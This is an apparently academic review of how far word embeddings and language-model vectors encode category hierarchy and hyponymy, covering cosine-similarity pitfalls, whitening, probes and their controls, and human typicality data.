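Language models keep separate tokens for "run", "Run" and "run" with a space in front. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of such tokens in the input vectors of six models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. For ten probe words, about two thirds of the five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. Ten words is a small sample, but the pattern held across all six models. These variants share a meaning, so their closeness isn't an error, but they can fill the top of a neighbour list before any co-hyponym appears.

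Word pieces can also raise the cosine. A tokeniser may split two long words into pieces and use one piece in both, as happened with words built on "magnet" in Shravan's tests. Averaging the vectors of the pieces then makes the words more similar, whatever they mean. If each word has two pieces, one of them shared, and the vectors of the distinct pieces have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine of the averages is 0.5. Names of species often share an element ("blackbird", "hummingbird"), so this can inflate the similarity within the categories that a WordNet test uses. The same can happen with FastText, which builds its vectors from strings of letters.

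### Cosines that training leaves open

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection: for some models, training does not determine the cosines at all. They work with matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems. Let $X$ be a table with a row for each user and a column for each film. The model approximates it by $XAB^\top$, where $A$ and $B$ have $k$ columns each. Row $b_i$ of $B$ is the vector of film $i$, a row of $XA$ is the vector of a user, and their inner product is the predicted entry. One common way to train the model is to minimise

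$$\lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert^2$$

where the second term, with a weight $\lambda$, discourages large values. Both terms depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. Now take any diagonal matrix $D$ without zeros on its diagonal, and replace $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$. The product is the same as before:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^\top = A\,D\,D^{-1}B^\top = AB^\top$$

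The new solution is therefore exactly as good as the old one. But each film's vector has changed from $b_i$ to $D^{-1}b_i$, and the cosine of two films is now

$$\frac{b_i^\top D^{-2}\, b_j}{\lVert D^{-1}b_i\rVert\,\lVert D^{-1}b_j\rVert}$$

which depends on $D$. For example, let two films have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ and a user the vector $(3, 1)$. The predictions are 4 and 2, and the films' cosine is 0. Double the films' first coordinate and halve the user's. The predictions are still 4 and 2, but the films are now $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, with a cosine of 0.6. Stretch the second coordinate instead and the cosine is $-0.6$. In the extreme case where $k$ equals the number of films, Steck and colleagues exhibit an optimal solution in which every film has a cosine of 0 with every other.

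The result depends on the penalty. Suppose the second term is $\lambda(\lVert XA\rVert^2 + \lVert B\rVert^2)$, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately. Stretching a dimension by a factor of $d$ in $XA$ and shrinking it by the same factor in $B$ then changes its contribution to the bracketed sum from $p + q$ to $d^2p + q/d^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the squared lengths of its columns in $XA$ and $B$. Only one positive $d$ minimises this contribution, so training determines the cosines, though Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones for measuring similarity.

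Skip-gram scores a word and its neighbour only by an inner product, and the basic method has no penalty on vector length. In principle, rescaling the dimensions of the word vectors can therefore change their cosines without changing any score, provided the neighbour vectors are rescaled the opposite way. The same is true of unembedding vectors if the rest of the network can make the opposite adjustment. In practice, the starting values and the optimiser determine which solution training reaches, and the outcome seems to be consistent. Mimno and Thompson trained skip-gram from ten random starts per setting, and the average inner product with the mean vector was practically identical each time. A consistent result can still be an accident of the training method, though. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them.

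*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem lies in the training, not the cosine. CLIP and other contrastive models scale their vectors to length 1 inside the training objective, and rescaling the dimensions would generally break that constraint. Scaling the vectors to length 1 after training does not help, because training has already fixed some $D$. The published proof is incomplete because it does not cover cases where stretching one dimension offsets shrinking another. For example, multiplying the squared coordinates of $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ by 1.5 and 0.5 preserves both lengths but raises the cosine from 0 to 0.5. With thousands of words in varied directions, however, each word adds an equation that $D$ must satisfy, and in general the only solution is to leave the dimensions unscaled.

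So the conclusion holds for a whole vocabulary, and the objection largely doesn't apply to the CLIP vectors that Jiang and colleagues use. The two sides also disagree less than the title of the reply suggests, because Steck and colleagues themselves recommend training on cosine similarity.

### Centring, removing components and whitening

Centring subtracts the mean vector from every embedding. In the idealised model above, this recovers $c_{ij}$ exactly, so averages of 0.65 and 0.525 return to 0.30 and 0.05. Another reason to centre unembedding vectors is that their shared mean does not affect the model's predictions. Subtracting the same vector from every $\gamma$ shifts all the model's scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

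The mean should come from a large vocabulary, not just the test words. Vectors centred on their own mean add up to zero, which forces some cosines to be negative. With only two categories in the list, this mostly lowers the between-category cosines, so the gap between them and the within-category cosines looks larger than it is.

A further step is to remove the top principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most. Mu and Viswanath (2018), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that these directions correlate with word frequency in static embeddings. Subtracting the mean and removing the top components raised word2vec's score for recovering categories by clustering from 72 to 82 out of 100 on one standard word list, but did not change GloVe's. But a top component may also encode a broad distinction, such as living things against artefacts, and removing it would then lower the cosines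 within those categories and raise the ones between them. Timkey and van Schijndel prefer to standardise each coordinate by centring it and dividing it by its standard deviation. This brought cosines closer to human similarity judgements.

These methods can change cosines a lot. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of research papers, centring, removing one component and rescaling lowered the median cosine from 0.833 to $-0.010$. Such a drop does not prove that the embeddings have improved. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring alone brings the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors close to zero, however unevenly the vectors are spread.

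Whitening is the most drastic remedy. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and write it as $C = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the principal directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the variance along each. The whitened vector is

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top (x - \mu)$$

Whitening centres the vectors, rotates them to line up with the principal directions and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that the covariance matrix becomes the identity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) applies a variant called ZCA whitening before cosine-based tests of word associations. ZCA whitening adds a final step that rotates the vectors back, which doesn't affect any cosine.

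Whitening stops a few strong directions from dominating, but it also amplifies weak ones that may be mostly noise. In *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks* (2026), which uses vectors for people rather than words, cosines before and after whitening had a correlation of only 0.70. The result also depends on how words are weighted. A plain average gives a rare word the same influence on $\mu$ and $C$ as a common one, whereas *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights words by frequency.

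The damage to category structure can be severe, and some of it follows from the algebra. Suppose a category makes up a fraction $f$ of the words used to compute $C$, and let $m$ be the mean of its whitened vectors. The variance in the direction of $m$ is 1, as in every direction, and the category's members alone contribute at least $f\lVert m\rVert^2$ to it. Hence $\lVert m\rVert^2 \le 1/f$. The average inner product of two members is about $\lVert m\rVert^2$, and whitened vectors in $d$ dimensions have an average squared length of $d$. If the members are of typical length, their average cosine cannot exceed about

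$$\frac{1}{f d}$$

In 300 dimensions, the limit is 0.03 for a category containing a tenth of the words, however tight the category was before whitening. There is effectively no limit for a category containing one word in a thousand. Whitening therefore restricts how tight broad categories such as "animal" can be, but it can leave narrow ones such as "metal" as tight as they were.

Results are even worse for small word lists. Whitening 200 words in 300 dimensions by their own covariance, after dropping the directions without variance, generally gives every pair the same cosine, $-1/199$, so the difference between categories is exactly zero.

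Over many whitened vectors of similar length, the typical size of a cosine is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, the same as for random directions. Whitening therefore produces near-right angles by default, so treating them as a sign of meaning requires evidence beyond that default. This matters in the dispute over whether language models encode the hierarchy as right angles. The model's predictions cannot be used to determine which cosines are the true ones, because the rest of the network could offset a rescaling of the unembedding vectors such as whitening.

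### Controls for a category test

The simplest way to control for frequency is to match it across pairs. If "eagle" and "sparrow" form a within-category pair, the between-category pair should join "eagle" to a vehicle word about as common as "sparrow". Restricting the list to words with a single sense removes the averaging problem, but such words tend to be rare, so applying both controls leaves few nouns to choose from. The experimenter should also remove inflected duplicates and words that share a token, centre the vectors using the mean of the full vocabulary, and report the raw cosines alongside the centred ones.

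The shuffled control has to account for frequency too. Shuffling across the whole list also breaks any link between category and frequency, so a gap caused only by frequency would still be mistaken for an effect of category. Shuffling only among words of similar frequency prevents this.

*Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (Quigley, 2026) adds two controls for measures that don't use category labels. The first compares the embeddings with random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. By one estimate, the neighbourhoods of word2vec and GloVe vectors have 26 to 27 dimensions, compared with 61 to 71 for the random vectors, so the real vectors have structure that anisotropy doesn't explain. The second control retrains the embeddings on shuffled text. This removed most of the difference in dimension, as it should if the difference came from the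 contexts of words. But in skip-gram, the shuffled text reproduced 91 per cent of another apparent sign of structure, the unusual overlap between the neighbourhoods of adjacent words. Even structure that passes such tests may not consist of categories. The tightest clusters that Quigley found in the released word2vec and GloVe vectors were rosters of athletes, stock phrases from news pages and groups of words with similar frequency.

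## Can cosine similarity, or a trained probe, tell a hyponym from other related words?

Even if a gap between categories survives all these controls, it shows only that the members of a category lie close together. "An eagle is a bird" is more specific because it relates a member to the category word rather than to another member, and it holds in only one direction.

### What closeness cannot express

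Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a threshold on it can't determine which of two words is the hyponym. Identifying the hyponym requires more information, such as the lengths of the vectors, their individual coordinates or their cosines with other words.

Closeness also doesn't carry over along a chain. The angle between $a$ and $c$ can be as large as the angle from $a$ to $b$ plus the angle from $b$ to $c$. If $x = \cos(a,b)$ and $y = \cos(b,c)$, then

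$$xy - \sqrt{(1-x^2)(1-y^2)} \;\le\; \cos(a,c) \;\le\; xy + \sqrt{(1-x^2)(1-y^2)}$$

If $\cos(a,b)$ and $\cos(b,c)$ are both 0.7, $\cos(a,c)$ can be anywhere from $-0.02$ to 1. "Eagle" could be close to "bird", and "bird" to "animal", while "eagle" and "animal" are slightly more than a right angle apart. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.7 across two links, each link needs a cosine of about 0.92. Across the five links from "canary" up to "animal", each needs about 0.987.

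The cosine between $a$ and $c$ is 0.49, the middle of the range, when the parts of $a$ and $c$ perpendicular to $b$ are also perpendicular to each other. If every link behaved like this, the cosine across five links would be $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. Hyponymy doesn't weaken along a chain in this way, since a canary is as much an animal as it is a finch.

### How cosines differ by relation

Cosine could still pick out hypernyms if their cosines fell in a separate range. *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation* (Baroni and Lenci, 2011) introduced BLESS, a dataset that makes this easy to check. It pairs each of 200 concrete nouns, such as "alligator", with co-hyponyms ("lizard"), hypernyms ("animal"), parts ("mouth"), attributes ("aquatic") and events ("swim"). It also includes random words, similar in frequency to the related ones, that at least two people judged unrelated to the noun.

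The vectors in this study predate word2vec and consist of weighted counts of neighbouring words. For each noun, Baroni and Lenci took the highest cosine with any word in each relation. When they counted only the two nearest content words on each side, co-hyponyms came closest, followed by events and hypernyms, then parts, then attributes, and finally random words. With a window of twenty words, hypernyms were no longer distinguishable from parts or attributes. When function words such as "the" also counted as neighbours, random nouns came as close as hypernyms. So hypernyms have no distinct range of cosines, and their rank depends on which neighbours one counts.

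Taking the highest cosine favours relations with more words. A noun in BLESS has 17 co-hyponyms on average but fewer than 7 hypernyms. If both sets of cosines came from the same normal distribution, the highest of 17 would exceed the highest of 7 by about 0.4 standard deviations. When Baroni and Lenci replaced the cosines with random numbers, random nouns, the largest group, scored highest. Group size alone therefore doesn't explain the real order, though it may explain part of the lead of co-hyponyms over hypernyms. *Visual Grounding of Inter-lingual Word-Embeddings* (2022) avoids the problem by averaging over all the words in a relation. It reports that the coarse pattern across relations is similar for embeddings trained on text alone and those adjusted with images.

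*HyperLex* (2016) describes several datasets derived from BLESS, one of which contains 5,835 noun pairs. Half are co-hyponyms, and the rest are hypernyms, parts and random pairs in equal numbers, according to *Network Features Based Co-hyponymy Detection* (2018). *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection* (2020) reports that a simple cosine cut-off is 79 per cent accurate on these pairs. Even if it classified every random pair correctly, it would misclassify about a quarter of the others. Trained classifiers reached up to 97 per cent accuracy, though with different vectors.

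BLESS leaves out synonyms because few concrete nouns have convincing ones. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compares the cosines of synonyms, antonyms and random words in three language models. In the middle layers of GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the average cosines were nearly identical for all the combinations tested, though anisotropy alone could produce this result.

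Cosine similarity can also rank the relations differently from people. In SimVerb-3500, a set of 3,500 verb pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 10, hypernym pairs average 6.01 and co-hyponyms 4.43. Accettulli Huber, Correia and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation invariant matrix statistics and computational language tasks*, found the opposite order in their vectors. They used an extension of skip-gram that gives each verb a 100-by-100 table of numbers rather than an ordinary word2vec vector. They then reduced each table to at most 28 sums, such as the sum of its diagonal, and subtracted the average over all verbs. In one version with 28 sums, the mean cosine was 0.256 for co-hyponyms and 0.139 for hypernym pairs.

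In another version the means were 0.204 and 0.133. This gap of 0.071 is only about twice the larger standard error. The paper reports it as 21.5 standard errors because a misplaced decimal point turned 0.071 into 0.71. The same relation had the higher mean in every version, but this hardly helps to classify individual pairs. On new pairs, a cosine cut-off told the two relations apart with a balanced accuracy of 52 to 56 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

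The word "months" shows why a hypernym can be further away than expected. In *Analyzing Structures in the Semantic Vector Space*, Hanselowski and Gurevych (2019) found that its nearest neighbours in word2vec included "August", "February" and "October", but also "month", "week" and "year". They then estimated a vector for what the names of the months have in common. It has the direction of the sum of the names' vectors, and its length is the shortest projection of any of those vectors onto that direction. When they subtracted this shared vector from "months", the neighbours became "weeks", "years", "days", "decades" and "quarters".

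"Months" is a hypernym of "August" and also a co-hyponym of "weeks". People write "six months ago" and "six weeks ago", but not "six Augusts ago". The vector for "months" has to reflect both roles, while "August" and "October" play nearly the same role. The members of a category may define it better than its name does. Hanselowski and Gurevych used four month names to compute a shared vector that picked out all twelve months and no other word in a vocabulary of 11,000.

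### Measures that have a direction

Before word embeddings became common, researchers looked for the direction of hyponymy in how widely people use a word. A general word should occur in more contexts than a specific one, and should occur in most of the specific word's contexts too. Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg (2016), in *Hypernyms under Siege*, compared many measures built on this idea. Let $x_c$ be the number of times word $x$ occurs in context $c$. The share of $x$'s use that $y$ covers is

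$$\text{cover}(x \to y) = \frac{\sum_c \min(x_c, y_c)}{\sum_c x_c}$$

Take some made-up counts. "Eagle" occurs 4 times with "nest", 3 with "wings", 1 with "soar" and 2 with "talons". "Bird" occurs 6 times with "nest", 5 with "wings", 2 with "soar", 4 with "seed" and 3 with "cage". The overlap is $4 + 3 + 1 = 8$. "Bird" therefore covers $8/10 = 0.8$ of the use of "eagle", but "eagle" covers only $8/20 = 0.4$ of the use of "bird". A measure called invCL combines how far $y$ covers $x$ with how far $x$ fails to cover $y$:

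$$\text{invCL}(x \to y) = \sqrt{\text{cover}(x \to y)\,\bigl(1 - \text{cover}(y \to x)\bigr)}$$

It gives $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.69$ for "an eagle is a bird" and $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.28$ for "a bird is an eagle".

Another measure, SLQS, uses entropy. A context such as "talons" goes with few words and has low entropy, while a context such as "large" goes with many and has high entropy. Let $E_x$ be the median entropy of the contexts most strongly associated with $x$. Then

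$$\text{SLQS}(x \to y) = 1 - \frac{E_x}{E_y}$$

which is positive when $y$ has the more general contexts. With entropies of 4 for "eagle" and 5 for "bird", the score is 0.2 in the right direction and $-0.25$ in the wrong one.

These measures have a mixed record. Shwartz and colleagues used each one to rank word pairs and computed the average precision, which is 1 if all the hypernym pairs come first. When the task was to separate hypernyms from all other relations in the BLESS dataset, invCL had the highest average precision among the first 100 pairs, 0.54. Over the whole ranking it scored 0.051, about what a random order would score, because hypernyms make up 5 per cent of the dataset.

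Results were better when hypernyms had to be distinguished from only one other relation at a time. On BLESS, a variant of SLQS distinguished hypernyms from co-hyponyms with an average precision of 0.995 among the 100 top-ranked pairs. But BLESS makes this comparison easy, because the 1,185 hypernym pairs in its test set share only 129 hypernyms, many of them very general words such as "animal" and "object". On a dataset where each hypernym occurs only once, in pairs such as "quirk" and "strangeness", measures of generality did poorly and measures of coverage did better.

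The assumption behind coverage is also doubtful. Shwartz and colleagues point out that people rarely write "the vertebrate barks", because they prefer the more specific word when they know it. A hypernym can therefore be absent from many of its hyponyms' most typical contexts.

These measures don't transfer directly to word2vec or language models either. In a vector of counts, each coordinate stands for a context and none is negative, so we can check whether one word's contexts include another's. A coordinate of a word2vec vector has no such meaning and can be negative. The lengths of two vectors can still help show which word is the hypernym. Accettulli Huber and colleagues guessed that the verb with the longer vector was the hypernym, and were right for 63 or 68 per cent of pairs, depending on how they measured length, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

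### Probes and typical hypernyms

A probe learns a rule for hyponymy from many labeled examples, so the experimenter doesn't need a formula in advance. Each example contains the vectors of two words and a label for whether one is a hypernym of the other. A common design joins the two vectors end to end and trains a logistic regression on the result. With this design, Shwartz and colleagues separated the hypernym pairs in BLESS from random noun pairs almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.995 among the 100 top-ranked pairs.

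Simple algebra shows that such a probe cannot have learned the relation itself. Its score for a pair is

$$s(x, y) = u \cdot x + w \cdot y + b$$

where training sets the vectors $u$ and $w$ and the number $b$. One term depends only on $x$ and another only on $y$, so exchanging the hypernyms of two pairs leaves the total unchanged:

$$s(\text{salmon}, \text{animal}) + s(\text{rifle}, \text{weapon}) = s(\text{salmon}, \text{weapon}) + s(\text{rifle}, \text{animal})$$

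Suppose the probe accepts pairs with a positive score. If it accepts both of the true pairs on the left, the sum of their scores is positive, so at least one of the false pairs on the right must also have a positive score. The probe therefore accepts that a salmon is a weapon or that a rifle is an animal. The same argument applies to a linear probe on the difference between the two vectors.

Shwartz and colleagues tested this by adding 139 such switched pairs to the random ones. The probe classified 121 of the switched pairs as hypernym pairs, and its average precision fell from 0.995 to 0.575. For a measure that combines cosine with coverage and needs no training, average precision rose slightly, from 0.818 to 0.882.

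Levy and colleagues had already described the underlying problem in 2015 and called it lexical memorisation. A probe learns that "animal" and "vehicle" are typical hypernyms and makes little use of the other word. Testing on words that were not in the training pairs only partly solves this, because similar words have similar vectors. If "device" is a typical hypernym in training, the probe will probably treat "appliance" as one too. Shwartz and colleagues found that scores didn't fall dramatically when they kept the training and test vocabularies apart. They suggest that the larger drop Levy and colleagues had found came from small training sets.

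Switched pairs are therefore a stricter control than new words alone. *Path-based vs. Distributional Information in Recognizing Lexical Semantic Relations* (2016) describes a dataset that includes false pairs for this purpose, such as "apple" and "animal", or "cat" and "fruit".

The same problem occurs with language models. In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise hypernyms from BERT's vectors. Cao and colleagues report that its accuracy was above 90 per cent when the hypernym was new but the other word had occurred in training. When both words were new, accuracy fell below 60 per cent, close to chance. The test used only 576 pairs, all of words with a single sense, so a larger test on ordinary words might still show higher accuracy.

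### Comparing vectors from separate sentences

Cao and colleagues ran that larger test in 2026, with unusually careful controls. They took nouns from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in which annotators had labelled the WordNet sense of each word, so an embedding of "board" in a sentence about planks is paired with the hypernyms for that sense. They built 2.7 million triplets from 68,228 noun occurrences. Each triplet contains two nouns and a label, which is either one of six relations or "unrelated".

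Their probe gives each relation $r$ its own matrix $W_r$ and computes the score

$$z_r = e_w^\top W_r\, e_v$$

for the vectors $e_w$ and $e_v$ of the two nouns. It then turns the scores into probabilities and picks the most likely relation. This bilinear form multiplies the coordinates of one word by those of the other, so the equation that trapped the simpler probe no longer holds. It can also express direction. If $W$ has a single non-zero entry, a 1 in the first row and second column, then the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ score 1 in that order and 0 in the other. For a fixed first word, $W_r^\top e_w$ is a direction in the space, and the probe tests whether the hypernyms of "eagle", for example, lie further along it than other words do.

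The two nouns of a triplet always came from different sentences, so neither noun's vector could contain information about the other noun. No noun in the test pairs occurred in any form in the training pairs, and training used only direct links such as eagle–bird. Cao and colleagues also trained the same probe on random vectors, from which it could learn only how common each relation is, and subtracted its score there from its score on the real vectors.

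The main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's predictions of a relation that are correct) and recall (the share of that relation's pairs that the probe identifies). The table gives the scores after subtraction for fastText and the last layers of three language models. ModernBERT and LLaDA use the context on both sides of a word, while LLaMA-3.1-8B uses only the context before it.

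| Score minus random control | fastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hypernym | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| F1, hyponym | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| F1, whole | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| F1, part | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| F1, synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| F1, antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| F1, unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Direction, hypernym | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
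| Transitivity, hypernym | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The probe was best at recognising unrelated words. It found weak traces of hypernymy in every kind of vector. LLaMA's F1 for hypernyms was 0.49 before subtraction, and random vectors scored about half that.

The direction score is the share of pairs for which the probe gives the right relation in one order and the reverse relation when the words are swapped. No model exceeded 0.18 on any relation after subtraction. Even before subtraction, LLaMA reached only 0.25 for hypernyms, so the probe was right in both orders for one pair in four. The design makes this somewhat harder than necessary because the probe has to learn the matrices for hyponyms and hypernyms separately. If one matrix were the transpose of the other, swapping the words would swap the two scores.

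Cao and colleagues tested transitivity by giving the trained probe indirect pairs, such as "robin" and "animal", that are two to nine links apart. Scores fell with distance for every model. LLaMA's score stayed above 0.10 for up to six links and was below zero at nine. The average scores for fastText and LLaDA were negative, meaning that probes on random vectors did better. Evidently, a rule for recognising a word's immediate hypernym doesn't work far up the hierarchy.

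Even the modest F1 scores may overstate how much the vectors encode the relation. The unrelated pairs were random, not switched, so a probe can still score better by learning that "object" is a typical hypernym. The bilinear form allows this, because if all vectors share a mean $\mu$, the score contains the term $\mu^\top W_r e_v$, which depends only on the second word. The 770,000 hypernym triplets are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from only 3,571 pairs of senses.

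Some of the signal also comes from the rest of the sentence. Cao and colleagues hid the noun from the models, or disrupted the mechanism that adds information from the surrounding words to its vector, and trained new probes. For hypernyms, the probe's score on LLaMA fell by 0.17 without the noun and by 0.06 without the proper context. On ModernBERT it fell by 0.11 and 0.15, so context mattered more than the noun for that model. A noun and its direct hypernym often occur in similar sentences. For example, "gym" and "building" both appear with words such as "in" and "contain", which suggest a physical structure. A sentence about "objects" gives fewer clues that a gym is an object, which may help explain why distant hypernyms are harder to recognise.

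### Why other studies report higher scores

Several studies found much more hierarchy in language models, mostly because they set up the test differently. Cao and colleagues discuss two studies of BERT. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021) could predict distances in WordNet from about twenty dimensions of BERT's vectors, but only for words in the same sentence. Lin and Ng (2022) found that when a probe recognised two links in a chain, it also recognised the indirect link about 80 per cent of the time. However, their training data included indirect links, so the probe didn't have to infer the relation from direct links alone.

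Diera and Scherp's results contrast most sharply, because they also tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of five classes: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms and random pairs. A linear probe on the best layer recognised 75 per cent of the hypernym pairs and 84 per cent of the hyponym pairs, compared with 20 per cent by guessing. The training and test words were different here too.

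But Diera and Scherp put both words into one prompt, such as "The word A relates to B", and averaged the vectors of all its tokens. By the middle layers, the model has processed the two words together and may have computed how they are related, in which case the probe would only have to extract the answer. Cao and colleagues computed each word's vector separately, so their test could detect the relation only from the positions of the two vectors. The two results are compatible, because a language model can recognise a hypernym when given both words even if no simple geometric rule connects their vectors.

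The difference is also wider because Diera and Scherp used equally common classes, picked the best layer and had no random-vector control. Their pairs also included verbs and adjectives. Only nouns and verbs have hypernyms in WordNet, so a probe can rule out hypernymy by detecting an adjective.

The probe did less well when the researchers tested direction by swapping the two words of each pair and reversing the label. Its accuracy on Llama fell from 88 to 81 per cent for hypernyms and from 89 to 65 per cent for hyponyms. Accuracy on random pairs stayed at 91 per cent, so changing the order alone didn't cause the drop. The probe seems to have relied partly on signs that two words are hierarchically related, without fully distinguishing which one is more general.

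Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, posed a different problem. They gave the model a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of" and looked for a linear map from the vector of "Tokyo" in one layer to the vector of "Japan" in a later layer:

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

They obtained $W$ from the model's computation by averaging how small changes in the child's vector change the parent's vector. Applying $W$ in reverse gives each parent a direction in the space of the children's vectors. To classify a new child, they chose the parent whose direction had the largest inner product with the child's vector. For places, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

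On Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right parent 75 per cent of the time, averaged over places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Using the average vector of a parent's children as its direction gave only 40 per cent. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct parents within the same domain and level, accuracy across four models fell from 74–84 per cent to less than 2 per cent. The method therefore does more than recognise that "Japan" is the sort of word that can be a parent, which is the mistake switched pairs expose.

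They also changed the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model prefer the new parent in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random changes of the same size. The success rate varied widely, and for research topics it was below 20 per cent in all four models.

This is good evidence that language models represent some hierarchies and use them. It doesn't contradict the low scores from separate sentences, because this experiment prompts for the parent and includes only facts the model already answered correctly. The method also only has to choose among possible parents, not determine whether two words are related or which is more general.

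Each of Sakata and colleagues' successful maps also covers only one domain and one step of the hierarchy, whereas the bilinear probe had to find one rule for all nouns. Maps for different steps can give inconsistent results. For "dolphin", the method correctly chose "Cetacea" at one level but then wrongly chose "Fish" at the next.

### Embeddings trained to carry the hierarchy

If ordinary embeddings represent hyponymy poorly, one can train new ones to represent it. The training data are "is a kind of" pairs, usually from WordNet, and the designer chooses a geometry that is asymmetric, unlike cosine similarity.

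Order embeddings use the coordinates. All coordinates are non-negative, and a hyponym should have values at least as large as its hypernym's in every one. For a hyponym $x$ and a hypernym $y$, training reduces the penalty

$$\lVert \max(0,\, y - x) \rVert^2$$

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately. If "eagle" is $(2,1,2)$ and "bird" is $(1,0,2)$, the penalty is 0 for "an eagle is a bird" and 2 for the reverse. Transitivity comes for free. If every coordinate of $a$ is at least as large as that of $b$, and every coordinate of $b$ at least as large as that of $c$, then the same holds for $a$ and $c$.

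Hyperbolic embeddings use a curved space that suits trees. In one common version, all points lie inside a ball of radius 1, and the distance between two of them is

$$d(u, v) = \operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \frac{2\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{(1 - \lVert u\rVert^2)(1 - \lVert v\rVert^2)}\right)$$

Distances grow rapidly towards the edge, which leaves room there for the many specific words, with general words near the centre. The points $(0.9, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$ are 5.20 apart, and a detour through the centre is only slightly longer, at 5.89. Similarly, the path between two leaves of a tree goes up to a common ancestor and down again. The distance is still symmetric, so identifying which word is the hyponym requires comparing how far the two words are from the centre.

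LEAR (Lexical Entailment Attract-Repel) adjusts ordinary word vectors so that a hyponym and its hypernym point in more similar directions and the hypernym's vector is longer. Cosine similarity then indicates that the words are related, and length indicates which is more general. Subspace embeddings represent each word as a subspace instead of a single vector. For example, "eagle" might be a line and "bird" a plane that contains it. Containment, like hyponymy, is asymmetric and transitive.

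We can learn little about ordinary embeddings from the success of these methods, because the hierarchy comes from the training pairs and the asymmetry from the designer's choice of geometry. Many of the links that such a method predicts may also follow logically from links in its training data. For example, if the training pairs include "an eagle is a bird" and "a bird is an animal", the method can infer that an eagle is an animal without using any information about language.

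Methods such as LEAR could reveal something about the original vectors if they correctly placed words that had no WordNet links in their training data, because the placement would have to rely on information already in those vectors. The methods would then serve as probes and need the same controls, including switched pairs and a comparison run that starts from random vectors.

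## Do embeddings match people's graded judgements of membership?

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, but WordNet doesn't record this difference. An embedding that disagrees with WordNet may therefore be poor, or it may be closer to how people use the category.

### Typicality and graded membership

Typicality is how good an example something is of its category. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) asked 209 students to rate 50 to 60 words in each of ten categories, such as fruit, furniture and birds, on a scale from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor example or not a member). The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them randomly into two groups, the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher. In nine of the ten categories, 95 per cent of the students gave the best example a 1. In an earlier study by Rosch,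 such ratings also predicted how quickly people judged whether sentences of the form "a robin is a bird" were true.

*Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) found that the most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members. If an embedding reflects those attributes, cosines should follow typicality, and "robin" should have a higher average cosine with other bird names than "penguin" does.

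Membership itself can also be a matter of degree. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, had thirty students answer yes or no to 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about bookends, and they often changed their own answers on such borderline items between sessions.

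A penguin is clearly a bird, though not a typical one, while it is unclear whether bookends are furniture. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed these data and found that a threshold connects typicality and membership. Few people accept an item as a member of a category if its typicality is below the threshold, and most accept it if its typicality is above. There were systematic exceptions, partly because unfamiliarity makes items seem less typical.

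### What HyperLex measures

*HyperLex*, a dataset by Vulić, Gerz and colleagues, contains 2,616 word pairs, 2,163 of nouns and 453 of verbs. Most come from a study of free association, in which people wrote down the first word that a cue brought to mind. The set includes hyponyms with their hypernyms, the same kind of pair in reverse order, co-hyponyms, parts with their wholes, synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words. More than 600 native English speakers answered "Is X a type of Y?" by moving a slider, and every pair received at least ten ratings. The final scores run from 0 to 10.

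Raters agreed closely with one another. On average, one person's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the mean of everyone else's, and the figure was about the same within each relation. The question was deliberately worded so that it didn't separate typicality from graded membership. As types of animal, "cat" and "cow" scored 10, "snake" 8.75 and "crab" 7.27. "Rabbit" scored 5.83 as a type of food.

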